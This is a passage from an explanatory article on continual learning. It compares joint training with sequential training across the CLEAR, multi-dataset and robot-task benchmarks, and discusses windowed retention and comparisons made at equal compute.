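They tested the theory on three benchmarks. The first, CLEAR, consists of photographs from 2004 to 2014, with one task per year. The second is a sequence of five unrelated datasets of cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. The third has ten simulated robot tasks, arranged from easy to hard. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are the average accuracy or success rate on the current task throughout training.

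| Benchmark | Joint | Separate | Benefit of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.681 | 0.465 | +0.216 |
| Five unrelated datasets | 0.430 | 0.470 | −0.040 |
| Robot tasks | 0.274 ± 0.353 | 0.514 ± 0.318 | −0.240 ± 0.03 |

The scores on CLEAR also show how the split works. The separate learner's extra error while learning was 0.227 and the joint learner's was 0.079, a difference of 0.148. Subtracting the measured instability of −0.066 gives a predicted benefit of 0.214, close to the measured 0.216. When each task lasted four times as long, the benefit fell to about 0.10 and instability was indistinguishable from zero. Joint training remained ahead at every duration tested.

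The five datasets shared one output layer with 30 classes, so the same output stood for a car model in one task and a kind of pet in another. This probably made joint training unnecessarily hard. In a more controlled test, Lanzillotta and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 images different random labels in different tasks. As the share of these images rose from 10% to 50%, instability increased from 0.014 to 0.137 and the benefit of joint training fell.

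The spread in the robot results is roughly as large as the scores themselves. Some of it probably reflects differences in task difficulty, since the separate learner mastered some tasks and never solved others. The difference between the learners is more precise than either score, but it also depends on how the experiment divided the training. Both learners made the same number of updates per task period, with the same batch size. Once all ten tasks were active, the joint learner's data was therefore spread over ten tasks, while the separate learner's data all came from one.

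The effect of joint training also depended on which robot tasks were trained together. When tasks were trained in pairs, performance on closing a drawer improved with almost every partner task, while performance on pushing an object usually got worse. Often one task in a pair improved and the other got worse. An average over tasks can hide these differences, as it can with the order of mathematics and science.

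### A window between the extremes

If neither learner is always best, a natural compromise is to train on only the last W tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this the Window algorithm, which keeps its parameters between tasks. With W = 1 it trains only on the current task, and as W grows it becomes the joint learner.

For quadratic losses, they find that the best window depends on how the tasks' solutions move. If the solutions stay within a bounded region, the learner should keep every task. Under steady drift it should keep only the current task, and in a random walk the best window is finite and larger than 1. In their simulated random walk, the best window contained 173 tasks when each task lasted a single step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. At every duration, the Window learner matched or beat both keeping every task and keeping only the current one. However, they calculated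 the window from the known drift and learning rate, which a real learner would have to estimate.

The result for steady drift differs from the earlier table, where pooling two tasks was best at v = 0.1, because the theory assumes fresh samples at every update, so old tasks cannot help by averaging out noise. In the table, each task has only 25 samples, and old tasks make up for the shortage. The joint learner's error after convergence then exceeds the separate learner's by 4v² − 0.032, which is negative for small v. With limited data, joint training can therefore have a permanent advantage that the quadratic theory leaves out.

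Lanzillotta and colleagues see the window as a simple case of a wider approach, in which a learner predicts what future tasks will look like and trains for them. Joint training amounts to predicting that future tasks will resemble the full set of past tasks. The researchers have not yet tested richer ways of predicting, such as a model that generates examples of likely future tasks.

### When old tasks still count

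All these arguments against joint training concern performance on current or future data, but some applications also depend on older data. A driving system that faces snow every winter cannot treat last winter's data as obsolete, and a language model may have to answer questions about events from ten years ago. A learner that adapts quickly to each task and forgets the last one would score well on lifelong error but be useless for these purposes.

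Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that full retention is not always optimal, and that joint training rightly remains the standard where memory matters more than real-time performance. Their measure also leaves out worst-case performance and fairness, which might favour keeping more of the past. Since the score comes from whichever task is current, a rare task contributes little to it, even if failing at that task would have serious consequences.

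### Comparing at equal cost

Even where joint training is the right standard, the result of a comparison depends on the resources given to each side. *Continual Learning* (2023), a survey of 77 papers from four leading conferences, found that many methods assume very little memory, while computation gets little attention in most of the papers.

For many developers, computation is a tighter constraint than storage. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) estimate that storing the whole CLEAR dataset costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. They therefore let every learner keep all past data but limited its training at each stage. On a stream that ended with 2.4 million images, each stage allowed 400 updates of 1,500 images each, enough to process about half of the stored images at the start and a quarter at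 the end.

They also gave fewer updates to methods that needed more computation per update. Distillation has to run the old network as well as the new one, so it received two thirds as many updates. Methods that search for the most useful old examples received half as many. Under these rules, no specialised method consistently beat simple replay of randomly chosen examples. On photographs of landmarks in order of upload, simple replay averaged 35.7% and the best distillation method 26.4%. With more computation, the difference at the end of the stream shrank from 11.4 points with 40 updates per stage to 3.9 with 400.

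The joint reference also needs a compute budget. Prabhu and colleagues gave theirs as much computation as the sequential learner had used so far, to use in a single training run on all the data. After 20 stages of 400 updates, each would have used 8,000 updates. As with language models, the budgets are equal only if a developer needs a single model at the end. Training a new reference after every stage under the same rule would take 84,000 updates in total.

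Differences in computation and storage also affect the studies in which sequential learners beat joint training. Wu and colleagues matched the number of epochs, but their sequential learner also ran a frozen copy of the old network. If that takes as much computation as Prabhu and colleagues assume for distillation, each sequential update used about 1.5 times as much computation as a joint update. Lanzillotta and colleagues matched the number and size of updates but did not count storage, and only the joint learner had to store old data. A fair comparison therefore has to specify how much computation each learner may use, when it may use it, and how much old data it may keep.
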